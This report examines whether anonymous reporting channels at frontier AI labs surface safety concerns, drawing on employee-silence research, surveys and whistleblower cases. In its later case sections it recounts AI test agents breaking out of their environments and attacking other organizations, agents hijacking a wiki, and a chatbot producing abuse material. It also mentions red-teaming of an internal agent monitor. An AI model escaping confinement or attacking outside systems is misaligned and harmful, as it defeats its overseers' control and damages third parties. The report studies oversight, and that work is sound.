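# Do anonymous reporting channels surface safety concerns in AI labs?

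## What a lab needs its employees to report, and the routes open to them

An anonymous reporting channel is a hotline, web form or similar system that lets employees raise a concern without anyone, including the recipient, learning who they are. Many large companies run one. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the organizations it covers to do so, according to Transparency International's *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?*. Some frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models) have also set up such channels, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

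Hotlines usually handle reports of fraud and harassment. At a frontier lab, the hope is that employees will also use them to report safety concerns. A safety concern is an employee's belief that a model, test, safeguard or decision at the lab could lead to serious harm, whether or not anyone has broken a law. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) similarly separates "AI Safety Concerns" from misconduct. Its examples of safety concerns include weak monitoring and gaps in red-teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a model to find out how it fails.

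### Four kinds of concern

The clearest example of what a lab needs its employees to report is someone skipping a risk test or cutting it short to meet a release date. Labs test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a person make a biological weapon. William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's technical staff for three years, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) that the company had pioneered parts of this testing but had also "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor".

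A safeguard can also be missing on a model that only the lab's own staff use. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), labs often run "helpful-only" models internally that comply with any request, and an internal research system, unlike a public chatbot, may be able to run code on company servers. An engineer might notice that nobody monitors what such a system does overnight.

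Labs also need employees to report security lapses. Saunders testified that for long periods OpenAI had vulnerabilities that would have let hundreds of engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

The last kind is a misleading statement to the board or the public. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal research group LawAI, gives the hypothetical example of a lab that finds its model gives very effective help with building explosives, then makes false public statements about the test results. A smaller-scale example is a board slide marked "testing complete" when the testing was not complete.

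Saunders's claims are one former employee's account. Few people outside OpenAI could have checked them at the time.

### Why outsiders rarely see these problems, and why many break no law

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an external interface before release (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). Such tests can show what a model does when prompted, but very little about whether the lab's monitoring works or who overruled whom before the launch. Outsiders see even less of models that stay inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found it unclear whether labs assess these models the way they assess released ones, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) still described policymakers and the public as lacking visibility into them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*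 (2025) observes that most of what outsiders know about a developer's practices comes from what the developer discloses.

AI labs have begun to give outside evaluators more access. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, placed one staff member with Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the exercise revealed several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting evaluators with employee-like access. But even a good evaluator examines only an agreed set of systems, so problems in the others are left for employees to notice.

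The law gives limited help to employees who report safety concerns, because dangerous conduct can be legal. A lab that releases a model without following its own published safety policy may not violate any statute, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes. LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model even though testing shows that users can, with a little effort, get extremely effective help with bioweapons from it. Unless a law forbids the release, an employee who reports it is not reporting a violation. California has since passed a statute covering some warnings of catastrophic risk, but Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (August 2026) still judged in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that many of the most serious frontier risks are not yet illegal.

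If a reporting form asks "what law or policy was violated?", an employee with a real worry about inadequate testing may close the page. Anti-corruption bodies already use a wider definition of wrongdoing. *Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Terracol, 2022), a Transparency International guide, includes any act or omission that "can cause harm", whether or not it is lawful. However, the wider definition makes some reports harder to resolve, because whether three days of testing were enough is a matter of technical judgment that an investigator cannot settle by looking up a rule.

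### Voice, silence and three kinds of report

Workplace researchers call it voice when an employee raises a problem or doubt with someone at work who could act on it. Much of this research goes back to the economist Albert Hirschman, who in 1970 treated voice as a way of "changing the objectionable state of affairs" (Nechanska, Hughes and Dundon, 2018, *Towards an integration of employee voice and silence*). *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) defines silence as withholding such input from people higher up. An employee who has no concerns is not silent in this sense, although to the board they look the same as one who is withholding them.

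Morrison's later work defines voice narrowly as informal, discretionary communication upward and excludes external whistleblowing, according to a summary on the website Psych Safety. Much of the research on voice is therefore about employees talking to their bosses. It bears only indirectly on hotlines, and hardly at all on taking a concern outside the company.

Reports differ in who knows who wrote them. In a hypothetical case, a lab plans to spend ten days testing a new model for bioweapons risks. The lab then moves the release date earlier and stops the tests after three days, but the summary for senior management describes them as finished. An engineer on the testing team knows the summary is false, and so do five colleagues.

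The engineer can tell a manager. This is a named report, so the manager knows who made it, and others may find out. The manager can ask questions immediately and perhaps restart the tests that afternoon, but may also be the person who stopped them.

The engineer can also go to an ombudsperson, a neutral member of staff whom employees can consult off the record. This is a confidential report, because the recipient knows who made it and promises to tell nobody else. Under the International Ombudsman Association's 2009 standards, an ombudsperson may break that confidence only where there appears to be an imminent risk of serious harm and no other reasonable option. Telling the ombudsperson does not count as giving notice to the organization under the same standards, so the lab still does not officially know about the concern. The Ombuds Blog (2026) reported in June that a draft revision keeps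 this rule. An ombudsperson also does not carry out formal investigations for the organization, according to the newer text in the International Ombuds Association's *Comparison Table for IOA Standards of Practice* (2022). An ombudsperson can advise the engineer, raise the matter with the engineer's permission, or point to the office that accepts formal notice. A compliance officer who promises to keep the engineer's name secret also receives a confidential report, but can open a file.

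The engineer can also report anonymously by filling in a web form without giving a name, so that even the recipient does not know who wrote the report. Some forms let the two sides exchange messages afterwards, so the recipient can still ask which tests were dropped. But only six people knew enough to write the report, so its author must be one of them. Transparency International warns that the content of a disclosure can identify its author even when everyone handling it is careful. It also records the usual objections that anonymous reports tend to lack detail and that a company has trouble protecting someone it cannot identify.

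### The routes

An employee at a frontier lab has roughly eight places to take a concern. The first five are inside the company.

| Route | Who learns the reporter's name | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | The manager, and perhaps soon the team | May have made the decision in question |
| Safety team | The team | Understands the problem but may not control the release |
| Legal, compliance or personnel department | The staff handling the case | May need engineers to explain the problem |
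| Hotline or web form | Nobody, if the reporter prefers | The facts may point to the author |
| Board of directors | Depends on the channel | Sits far from the technical work |
| Regulator | Depends on the channel | Needs legal powers and technical staff |
| Outside evaluator | The evaluator | Works within the access the lab grants |
| Press | Usually the journalist | Can publicize a problem but not repair it |

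The labs steer employees toward the routes at the top of this table. OpenAI tells staff that safety concerns are often best raised in normal business discussions, because judging them takes a lot of context, and offers its compliance team and its anonymous "Integrity Line" for cases where that fails. It also tells them they may go to outside authorities at any time without notifying the company. Anthropic describes three channels: an emergency alert system, a general forum for concerns, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety commitments. On a strict reading, the engineer's skipped test would belong in the anonymous channel only if that policy required the test.

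Reporting routes outside the lab are changing fastest. External evaluators who work inside a lab can interview its staff, and Charnock and colleagues propose that these evaluators take serious unresolved concerns to the board, and to a government body if the board does not deal with them. Among the cases it could identify over the previous year, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders, found that anonymous disclosures through journalists far outnumbered disclosures by people who gave their names.

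### Six steps, and what counts as surfacing

Whatever the route, a concern has to get through six steps before it does any good.

1. Someone notices it. The flaws that METR found at Anthropic had apparently failed here, and no reporting channel could have helped.
2. Someone voices it. The engineer decides that speaking is worth the trouble and the risk of retaliation, which is any penalty for reporting, from dismissal to being left out of meetings.
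3. Someone independent of the problem receives it. Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, gives as a bad example a phone line to a single board member who can tell who is calling and can bury whatever might embarrass the company.
4. Someone investigates. In the engineer's case this means comparing the test plan with the logs. OpenAI does not regard its review of a safety concern as a formal investigation; the aim is to find out whether the right people are deciding on sufficient information.
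5. Someone acts, by running the missing tests or delaying the release. A reasoned decision to change nothing also belongs here.
6. Someone answers the reporter. In one of Saunders's imagined cases an employee waits out a 30-day response period, hears nothing, and goes to a journalist.

Surfacing means bringing a true concern that decision-makers did not already know about to someone who can act on it in time. Reporting channels exist to do this, but a count of reports does not measure it. Suppose a lab's hotline receives 200 reports in a year. Most are about pay and office quarrels. Twelve are about safety, but management already knew about all twelve, so the hotline surfaced no safety concerns. A second lab's hotline receives only four reports, but one surfaces the skipped test two days before release.

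Changes in the number of reports are also ambiguous. The number can rise because the lab has become more careless or because employees have started to trust the hotline, and it can fall because people now settle their concerns in meetings or because they have given up on raising them. It also excludes concerns that nobody voiced, so there is no known total to compare it with.

### Where the demand came from

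The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* publicly called for anonymous channels at AI labs on June 4, 2024. The press had recently reported that OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements or lose equity they had already earned. Thirteen people signed the letter, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees and two with ties to Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

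Their argument started from what the companies know and others do not. Without effective government oversight, they wrote, "current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them accountable". Confidentiality agreements stood in the way, and so did the law: "Ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity". They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

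1. No agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk, and no retaliation for such criticism through a person's vested financial benefits.
2. A "verifiably anonymous process" for raising risk-related concerns with the board, with regulators and with "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise".
3. A culture of open criticism, in which employees may also raise concerns publicly so long as they protect trade secrets.
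4. No retaliation against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In the second and fourth principles, the signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, "concerns should be raised through such a process initially". Until then, they argued, employees should keep their freedom to go to the public.

The signatories did not define "verifiably", but it most naturally means that employees should be able to check for themselves that the company cannot identify them. Saunders, one of the thirteen, later explained the choice of recipients. An employee who trusted the company's leadership would use normal channels, so a report should reach the board and outside bodies at the same time, allowing someone without a conflict of interest to weigh it.

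According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline". The company had introduced the line that April. The letter's signatories also wanted anonymity that employees could verify and recipients outside the company. In its 2026 policy, OpenAI assures staff that it has "no way to access the metadata to determine your identity", and reports made through the line go to its own compliance team.

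## Finding out how much employees leave unsaid, and why

Estimating how many concerns employees keep to themselves requires asking them. Researchers have done this in many kinds of workplace, but rarely in AI labs, and their results don't provide a rate that a lab could apply to itself. The results are more useful for understanding why people hold back, which matters because anonymity removes only some of the reasons.

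### What forty employees kept from their bosses

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, financial services, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other industries. Of these, 34 (85%) had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they considered important. Only about half generally felt comfortable speaking up at work.

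The most common unspoken topic was poor performance by a colleague or boss, which 37.5% of the interviewees mentioned. Problems with how the organization worked came next, at 35%. A man at a nonprofit described a habit that would be dangerous on a team testing AI models: "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything".

The 85% is weak evidence of how common silence is. Milliken and colleagues recruited from four part-time MBA classes and told students the study was about raising problems with superiors, so people with a story to tell may have been more likely to volunteer. The figure also counts anyone who had held back even once, on any subject, including pay. The reasons people gave probably generalize better to other workplaces than the 85% does. The table below lists them, with percentages converted to numbers of people. Its last column is an inference,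 since the interviews did not test any reporting channel.

| Reason for silence | People (of 40) | Would anonymity help? |
|---|---|---|
| Low rank or little experience | 13 | Partly: it hides the person's rank but not their doubt about being right |
| Being seen as a troublemaker or complainer | 12 | Yes, if nobody guesses the author |
| A structure or culture closed to upward communication | 12 | Little |
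| Damaging a working relationship | 11 | Yes, if nobody guesses the author |
| Nothing would change | 10 | No |
| Losing a job or promotion, or other punishment | 9 | Yes, if nobody guesses the author |
| Hurting or embarrassing someone else | 8 | No |
| An unsupportive supervisor | 8 | Only by going around the supervisor, which a named report to someone else also does |

Fewer people mentioned formal punishment than harm to their reputation. Milliken and colleagues suggest that coworkers stop trusting a "troublemaker" and leave them out of discussions, which makes cooperation harder and eventually hurts the person's own work. They present this as speculative theory, but it would explain why a company's promise not to fire anyone for reporting might reassure so few people, since coworkers could still stop sharing results with a researcher who kept their job.

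Many interviewees had learned to keep quiet by watching others, so one mishandled report can discourage people who have never tried to report anything. One woman at a financial firm knew that a colleague had complained to the boss and got a dismissive answer. She concluded that complaining would get her nowhere and only make her look bad.

### Rules that nobody has tested

Some people stay silent without having seen anyone suffer for speaking. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, looked for the beliefs behind this. They began with interviews at a large corporation, where employees held back even suggestions that would have helped the company. They then used surveys to see whether the same beliefs turned up elsewhere, and whether these helped to explain silence. They did, for five beliefs:

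- The boss identifies with the current way of working and will take criticism of it personally.
- One needs solid data or a solution before speaking.
- One should not go over the boss's head.
- One should not embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up hurts one's career.

People treat these beliefs as common sense and seldom check them against how a particular boss behaves. According to Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, a summary of the research, Detert and Edmondson found that employees sometimes stay silent without strong fear, because speaking just "seems wrong or out of place".

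The belief that employees need solid data before they raise a concern may do the most harm at an AI lab. The engineer whose team cut its bioweapons tests short knows that the summary for management is false, which is solid enough to report. A colleague who only suspects that even the planned ten days of testing would have been too few may wait for proof that arrives after the release. An anonymous form does not help with this belief, because a person who thinks it improper to raise a half-formed worry will also think it improper to submit one anonymously. A lab can help more by stating on the form that it wants unproven doubts.

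### Speaking up a lot while holding a lot back

Employees who often speak up in meetings may still be holding a lot back. In *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) found that voice (speaking up) and silence (holding back) are nearly independent. Their meta-analysis of earlier studies estimated the correlation between the two at −0.15. If more of one always meant proportionately less of the other, the correlation would be −1.

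On any single issue, a person either speaks up or stays silent, so the two are independent only across many issues. The engineer may complain every week about slow testing software and never mention the false summary.

Voice and silence also seem to have different causes. Sherf and colleagues compared perceived impact, the belief that speaking up will change something, with psychological safety, a team's shared belief that members will not be punished or humiliated for raising problems. Perceived impact was more closely tied to voice, and psychological safety to silence. According to *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, Psych Safety's summary of the research, perceived impact accounted for 67% of the variation in voice that the analysis could predict, and psychological safety for 28%. For silence, psychological safety accounted for 85% of the predictable variation and perceived impact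 for 11%. These are shares of the predictable variation only, so they do not mean that a lack of safety causes 85% of silence.

The meta-analysis covered 162 papers, with voice data from more than 50,000 people but silence data from only about 12,500. Sherf and colleagues then surveyed a panel repeatedly over six months and found the same pattern. In the panel, voice and silence did not predict later beliefs about impact and safety, which makes it less likely that they cause those beliefs rather than result from them.

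Psych Safety reports the resulting suggestion that companies visibly follow through on what employees raise, so that they speak up more, and protect them from punishment, for instance through anonymous channels, so that they stay silent less. The advice on protection supports anonymous reporting, but indirectly, because the data are about people's beliefs, not what happened after a company opened a channel.

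This is in some tension with the interviews, in which people cited futility slightly more often than punishment as a reason for silence. Perhaps people who expect no result stop bothering to speak up but do not feel they are withholding anything, so they score low on both voice and silence. If so, a questionnaire about "withholding" would miss some of the people a lab most needs to hear from.

Psych Safety calls the finding about separate causes the most consequential in Morrison's 2023 review of the field. Its summary also notes that warning about a problem makes people more anxious, while proposing an improvement makes them prouder. Nearly all safety concerns are warnings, so a lab can't assume that staff who offer many ideas in meetings would also say a test was inadequate.

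In three studies described by NYU's Stern business school, people who felt they had little power at work were also more likely to withhold concerns, but much less so when they thought their supervisor was open to input. One study was a laboratory experiment, and the other two were surveys, one of healthcare workers and one of employees in many industries.

### When several people know

A problem can also go unreported because everyone who knows about it assumes that someone else has reported it. Of the 34 people in the 2003 interviews who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. This shows that unspoken concerns are often shared, but not that people kept quiet because others knew, since most said they were afraid or thought speaking up would be futile.

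*The Voice Bystander Effect* (Hussain, Shu, Tangirala and Ekkirala, 2019) tested the causal claim with a field study and experiments. Employees were less likely to speak up when they thought their peers had the same information, because each felt less responsible for passing it on. Each of the six people who know about the skipped tests could reasonably assume that one of the other five, perhaps the most senior, has already told someone.

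Employees may stay silent because they fear a penalty, believe that nothing will change, or assume that someone else will speak, and each reason calls for a different remedy. Anonymity addresses fear, provided the details of the report do not identify its author. People who expect nothing to change need to see what happened after earlier reports. When employees assume that someone else will speak, a lab can make one named person responsible for reporting any shortened test, or ask each team member separately whether the tests were completed.

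Anonymity may make the last problem worse. When someone objects in a meeting, the others hear it, but if an engineer fills in a web form instead, the other five cannot tell whether the lab has received six reports or none.

### How often scientists report what they see

The research so far counts people who have ever kept quiet. For judging a reporting channel, a more useful measure would be the share of problems that nobody reports. Titus, Wells and Rhoades came closer to measuring this in *Repairing Research Integrity* (*Nature*, 2008). They asked 2,212 researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health about suspected misconduct in their own departments over the previous three years. The respondents described 201 incidents that met the federal definition of misconduct, which covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. As far as the respondents knew, someone had reported 58%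 of the incidents to the institution, and nobody had reported 37%.

These numbers look better than the 85% in the interviews partly because they measure something else. If five colleagues see a falsified figure and one reports it, four have stayed silent but the institution still finds out. For a lab, the share of problems that nobody reports matters more than the share of people who stay silent.

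AI labs employ many people with similar training, so the study is a closer comparison than a survey of office workers. But falsifying data breaks a rule that every scientist knows, and universities have officials assigned to receive such allegations. A researcher who thinks a lab tested a model too little has no comparable rule to cite, so the unreported share at AI labs might well be above 37%. No survey has measured that share at a frontier lab.

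Asking people what they *would* do is easier than finding out what they did, and many company surveys stop there. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) reports a meta-analysis of 193 correlations from 26 samples, with 18,781 people. Features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to the intention to report than to actual reporting, so a factor that seems to encourage reporting in a hypothetical case may do much less in a real one. This is a reason to distrust a survey result that 90% of staff would use the hotline, though the analysis doesn't show how much to lower the figure.

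### What AI staff have said

In October 2026, the marketing firm Movchan Agency published a survey of AI workers. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry, and 40% fear of losing equity or vesting.

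The 82% figure cannot be applied to frontier labs as it stands, because "AI workers" could include anyone from a researcher at OpenAI to a developer adding a chatbot to a shopping site. We would first need to know how many people answered, how the agency found them and how many of them worked at frontier labs.

The question's wording is a problem even if the sample was good. It asked about a "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern, so it also counted people who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales demonstration. It also specified professional risk as the reason for silence. Someone who said nothing because it seemed pointless had no accurate way to answer, so the survey cannot show whether fear or futility matters more. The 82% figure is also slightly below the 85% from the interviews with MBA students more than twenty years earlier, so it gives no reason to think that AI workers are unusually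 silent.

The survey's reasons for staying silent are more useful. Neither blacklisting nor lost equity appears as a separate category in the 2003 interviews, and both are plausible reasons where a few companies hire from each other and pay partly in shares. A lab designing its own survey should offer them as possible answers. An employer can impose either penalty only if it knows or suspects who spoke up, so in principle anonymity protects against both.

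Interviews with frontier lab insiders give more detail but no rates. In 2025 some of them told the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) that employees often did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking how it worked. Another expected subtle, indirect consequences for using official channels, and thought dismissal less likely. AIWI campaigns for stronger whistleblower protection, and people who distrust their employer are probably more willing to talk to it. Still, a lab can easily remedy the discomfort about asking by putting the instructions where staff can read them without contacting anyone.

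Some employees may also stay silent to keep their influence over key decisions. The consultancy Gladstone AI had earlier spoken to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, for a report that the US State Department commissioned. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes concerns that some lab employees shared privately with Gladstone. One worried about weak measures for keeping a future system under control, and others worried about security. According to Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, many of them expected to lose their ability to influence key decisions later if they went public.

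That is a penalty, but an employee might accept it for good reasons. A researcher who believes the next model will be more dangerous than this one may decide to save their influence for it. Harris was talking about public disclosure, but the same reasoning could apply to a named report inside the company. An anonymous report would let the researcher keep that influence, though they couldn't use it to argue for the report.

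Other surveys that seem relevant do not measure how much AI lab employees leave unsaid. HRreview's *Employees 'stay silent' over harmful AI errors at work* describes research by Writer, which sells AI software, in which three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behavior internally. Those employees use AI at work rather than build it. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports what worries nearly 4,000 AI researchers, most often malicious use (10.6%), but not whether they told anyone. Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (November 2026) reports frustration among Google DeepMind employees in London over legally binding limits on what they can say publicly, but someone bound by those limits may still speak freely to a manager.

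The most relevant survey is one that AIWI developed with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers which concerns employees could raise, what stops them, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels people use. AIWI plans to publish a report on the results, but a board is unlikely to learn much about its own lab from it, because respondents don't have to name their employer and AIWI says it will not compare or rank companies.

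### How to run a silence survey

A lab that wants to know how much its own employees leave unsaid has to commission a survey. An outside body, such as a university team, should collect and keep the answers, because employees who fear the company will not tell its personnel department that they kept quiet. The outside body should give the lab only totals, and none for very small groups. If a team has six members, reporting that "one person on this team withheld a concern about testing" may be enough to make the lab look for that person. Some survey methods also use randomness to hide individual answers.

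Survey organizers have to check that respondents really work at the lab without learning who they are. AIWI, for example, recruits through routes that give some indication of where people work, asks questions that only insiders could answer, and looks for contradictory responses. It also says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, although it promises "no metadata collection" on the same web page. AIWI may mean only that it collects nothing identifying, but a survey should state exactly what it records, because a nervous employee could read the two statements and close the page.

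The questions should concern real events in a fixed period, since intentions are a poor guide to action. Milliken and colleagues asked interviewees for specific instances and then for the details, and a questionnaire can do much the same:

1. In the past 12 months, did you see or learn of anything at work that you thought could lead to serious harm? (Yes / No / My work would not have shown me)
2. Think of the most serious case. What did it concern: testing, safeguards, security, a misleading statement, or something else?
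3. Did you tell anyone who could act on it? If so, whom, and how soon?
4. As far as you know, did anyone else tell such a person?
5. If you told nobody, what held you back?
6. If you told someone, what happened next?

The first question separates people who saw no problem from people who saw one but didn't report it. Its third answer matters because a recruiter who saw no problem is poor evidence that the models are safe. The fifth question should provide an empty text box before showing a list of reasons, so that the list doesn't influence what people write. The list should include fear of a penalty, the belief that reporting would change nothing, the belief that someone else had already spoken, "I wasn't sure I was right" and "I didn't know where to go".

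Suppose a lab has 400 employees and 300 respond to a survey. 240 of them saw nothing worrying or were not in a position to, and 60 had a concern. Of those 60, 36 told someone who could act and 24 did not, so the silence rate is 24 out of 60, or 40%. A manager could also divide 24 by all 300 respondents and tell the board that "only 8% stayed silent". The arithmetic would be correct, but the figure would be very misleading because it includes 240 people who had no concern to report.

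Because 100 people did not respond, the true rate could be anywhere from 15% (24 out of 160), if all of them had a concern and voiced it, to about 78% (124 out of 160), if all of them had a concern and kept quiet. Neither extreme is likely, but frightened employees may be the least willing to answer, so the lab should publish the response rate next to the result.

The 24 people who stayed silent may know of fewer than 24 hidden problems. If 14 of them say a colleague had already told someone, that leaves ten whose concerns may never have reached anyone who could act, and several of those ten may be describing the same shortened test. The answers about subject matter help estimate how many separate problems there are, but a survey that protects its respondents can't establish the exact number.

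Someone may also use the text box to describe a danger that still exists. The organizers need to decide beforehand what they will do in that case, and tell respondents before they begin. If the university team may not pass on individual answers, the organizers should say so at the top of the survey and link to a channel whose staff can act on a report that day. Otherwise an employee could describe a missing safeguard and wait for the lab to fix it, not realizing that the answer went only to a research database.

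## How safety concerns at AI labs have come to light

In most publicly known cases, managers at an AI lab heard about a safety concern before the public did, and they usually knew who had raised it. The concern then became public through resignations, news reports and open letters. No one in the accounts of these cases describes using an anonymous internal channel. This doesn't show that such channels fail, because the public wouldn't hear about a concern that a lab settled quietly. The cases are more useful for showing where a concern can stall after someone raises it.

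### AIWI's twenty-two cases

AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* covers six people who gave their names and sixteen disclosures that insiders made anonymously through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI selected these 22 cases from more than 70 that it reviewed. It worked from public sources and did not ask the companies for their side.

All six named people first raised their concern inside the company, and AIWI found some change at the company in every case. But only one, Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI, worked at a company whose main business is frontier AI. The others worked at Facebook, Google, Tesla and Microsoft, often on products other than frontier AI. Jack Poulson, for example, spent about a month asking Google to explain its plans for a censored Chinese search engine, then resigned. The finding that people try internal channels first is therefore based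 mainly on cases at large technology companies that don't focus on frontier AI.

The fact that companies changed in every case is also less impressive than it sounds, because people are more likely to remember and collect cases that had a result. The results also did not always help the person who spoke up. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety concerns at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed.

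The sixteen anonymous cases involve frontier labs more often. Six concern OpenAI and five concern xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In one case, more than 30 current and former xAI data labelers reported that the company's chatbot, Grok, had produced child sexual abuse material when users asked for it. According to AIWI, xAI's safety team had raised concerns about such material internally, but nobody acted on them.

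An OpenAI case from April 2025 closely resembles the hypothetical engineer's skipped bioweapons tests. Insiders told journalists that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days and had tested earlier versions of the models instead of the ones it released. They added that when testers had six months, they found some dangerous capabilities only after two months, so a test lasting days could have missed them.

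AIWI writes that in each of the anonymous cases it summarizes, internal channels were missing for that concern, were inadequate, or were part of the problem. AIWI does not say in its summary which failure occurred in which case, although the remedies differ. A lab with no channel needs to open one, while a lab whose compliance team does not act on reports needs to send them to someone else.

James Ball, a journalist who has worked extensively with whistleblowers, says in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that sources usually raise a concern informally more than once, and that almost all then try an official channel and fail before they approach the media. This offers some support for the view that people first raise concerns internally, although a journalist rarely meets the people for whom the official channel worked.

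These insiders were anonymous to the public, but a journalist usually knows who a source is, so most of the sixteen disclosures were probably closer to confidential reports than to anonymous ones. They suggest that many insiders want someone to protect their names, but not that the same people would trust a web form run by their employer.

One of the sixteen cases may have made that trust harder to earn. In February 2026, insiders disclosed that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, email and documents. The team used it to compare news articles containing leaked information with internal communications and identify employees who had had access to that information. AIWI does not report that anyone used the tool on hotline reports, but an employee who has heard about it may still hesitate to type a detailed concern into any company system.

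### Warnings that reached the top

In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about its technology. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI told its employees about the breach in April of that year but did not tell the public or the FBI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager, then sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets.

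Aschenbrenner made this report to OpenAI's board under his own name. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. In The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times article, Aschenbrenner says the stated reason was leaking other information outside the company, and argues that the dismissal was politically motivated. The public learned of the breach only from that article, more than a year after the staff did.

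A more serious case came to light in September 2026. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken out of their test environments and attacked other organizations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. The New York Times saw the messages, and its account appears in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

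The employees in this case had already done much of what a reporting system is supposed to achieve. They noticed a specific problem, raised it months ahead, reached people with the power to act, and got an answer. Their warning failed because the people who received it also wanted to keep the release date. An anonymous email to the same executives would probably have received the same answer, or none. A report that also went to the board or to an outside evaluator, as William Saunders proposed in 2024, would have reached someone with less of a stake in the schedule, though nobody can know whether they would have stepped in.

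The warning was about the right weakness, though more monitoring might not have prevented the attack. Karl Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah argue in an opinion piece, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), that OpenAI failed to monitor the reasoning of the agents involved even after catching them breaking confinement. Koch founded AIWI and is not a neutral observer of the labs.

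The executives knew the names of the two employees who wrote to them. The employees withheld their names only later, when they spoke to the newspaper, which was when they most needed protection.

Sometimes management knows about a problem and the public does not. Earlier in 2026, another group of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that September. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks. An internal hotline is little help to employees in that position, because the people who would receive the report probably know already. The employees' objection is that the company has not told anyone else, and only external disclosure or a change of mind by management can fix that.

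### Leaving in order to speak

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement for departing staff. This put at risk about $2 million of vested equity, which was 85% of his family's net worth. He then described the refusal on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss the risks of AI. According to a LessWrong post cited by AIWI, more than 500 former employees were bound by such agreements, and only five had been publicly confirmed as released.

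An anonymous report about the agreements would have been unusually safe, because hundreds of people had nearly the same document and nobody could have guessed who wrote the report. But anonymity could not have protected anyone who refused to sign, because the company knew who had signed.

Kokotajlo's decision helped bring about the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In July 2024 other insiders complained that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements seemed to require permission before staff could speak to regulators. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to prevent such disclosures, and published its whistleblowing policy that October, according to Transformer. AIWI credits the case with influencing California's 2025 law and a proposed federal one, but elsewhere in the same text says the direct link is unknown, which is the safer reading.

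Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, giving up equity that would have vested two months later. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the post had more than 115 million views within days.

Coxon, whom the press called a whistleblower, feared that pressure to race would lead Anthropic to cut corners later, but he did not reveal a hidden problem there. In an interview for Mills (2026), *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. His concern involved no skipped test or false summary that an investigator could check, and Anthropic's leaders already knew the general argument.

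His colleagues' response is more informative about the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Several other current employees also endorsed the warning. At least some staff at Anthropic evidently felt able to raise a serious concern publicly under their own names. But senior researchers are the least likely to fear for their jobs, so this is weak evidence of whether a junior engineer would feel able to complain about a particular test.

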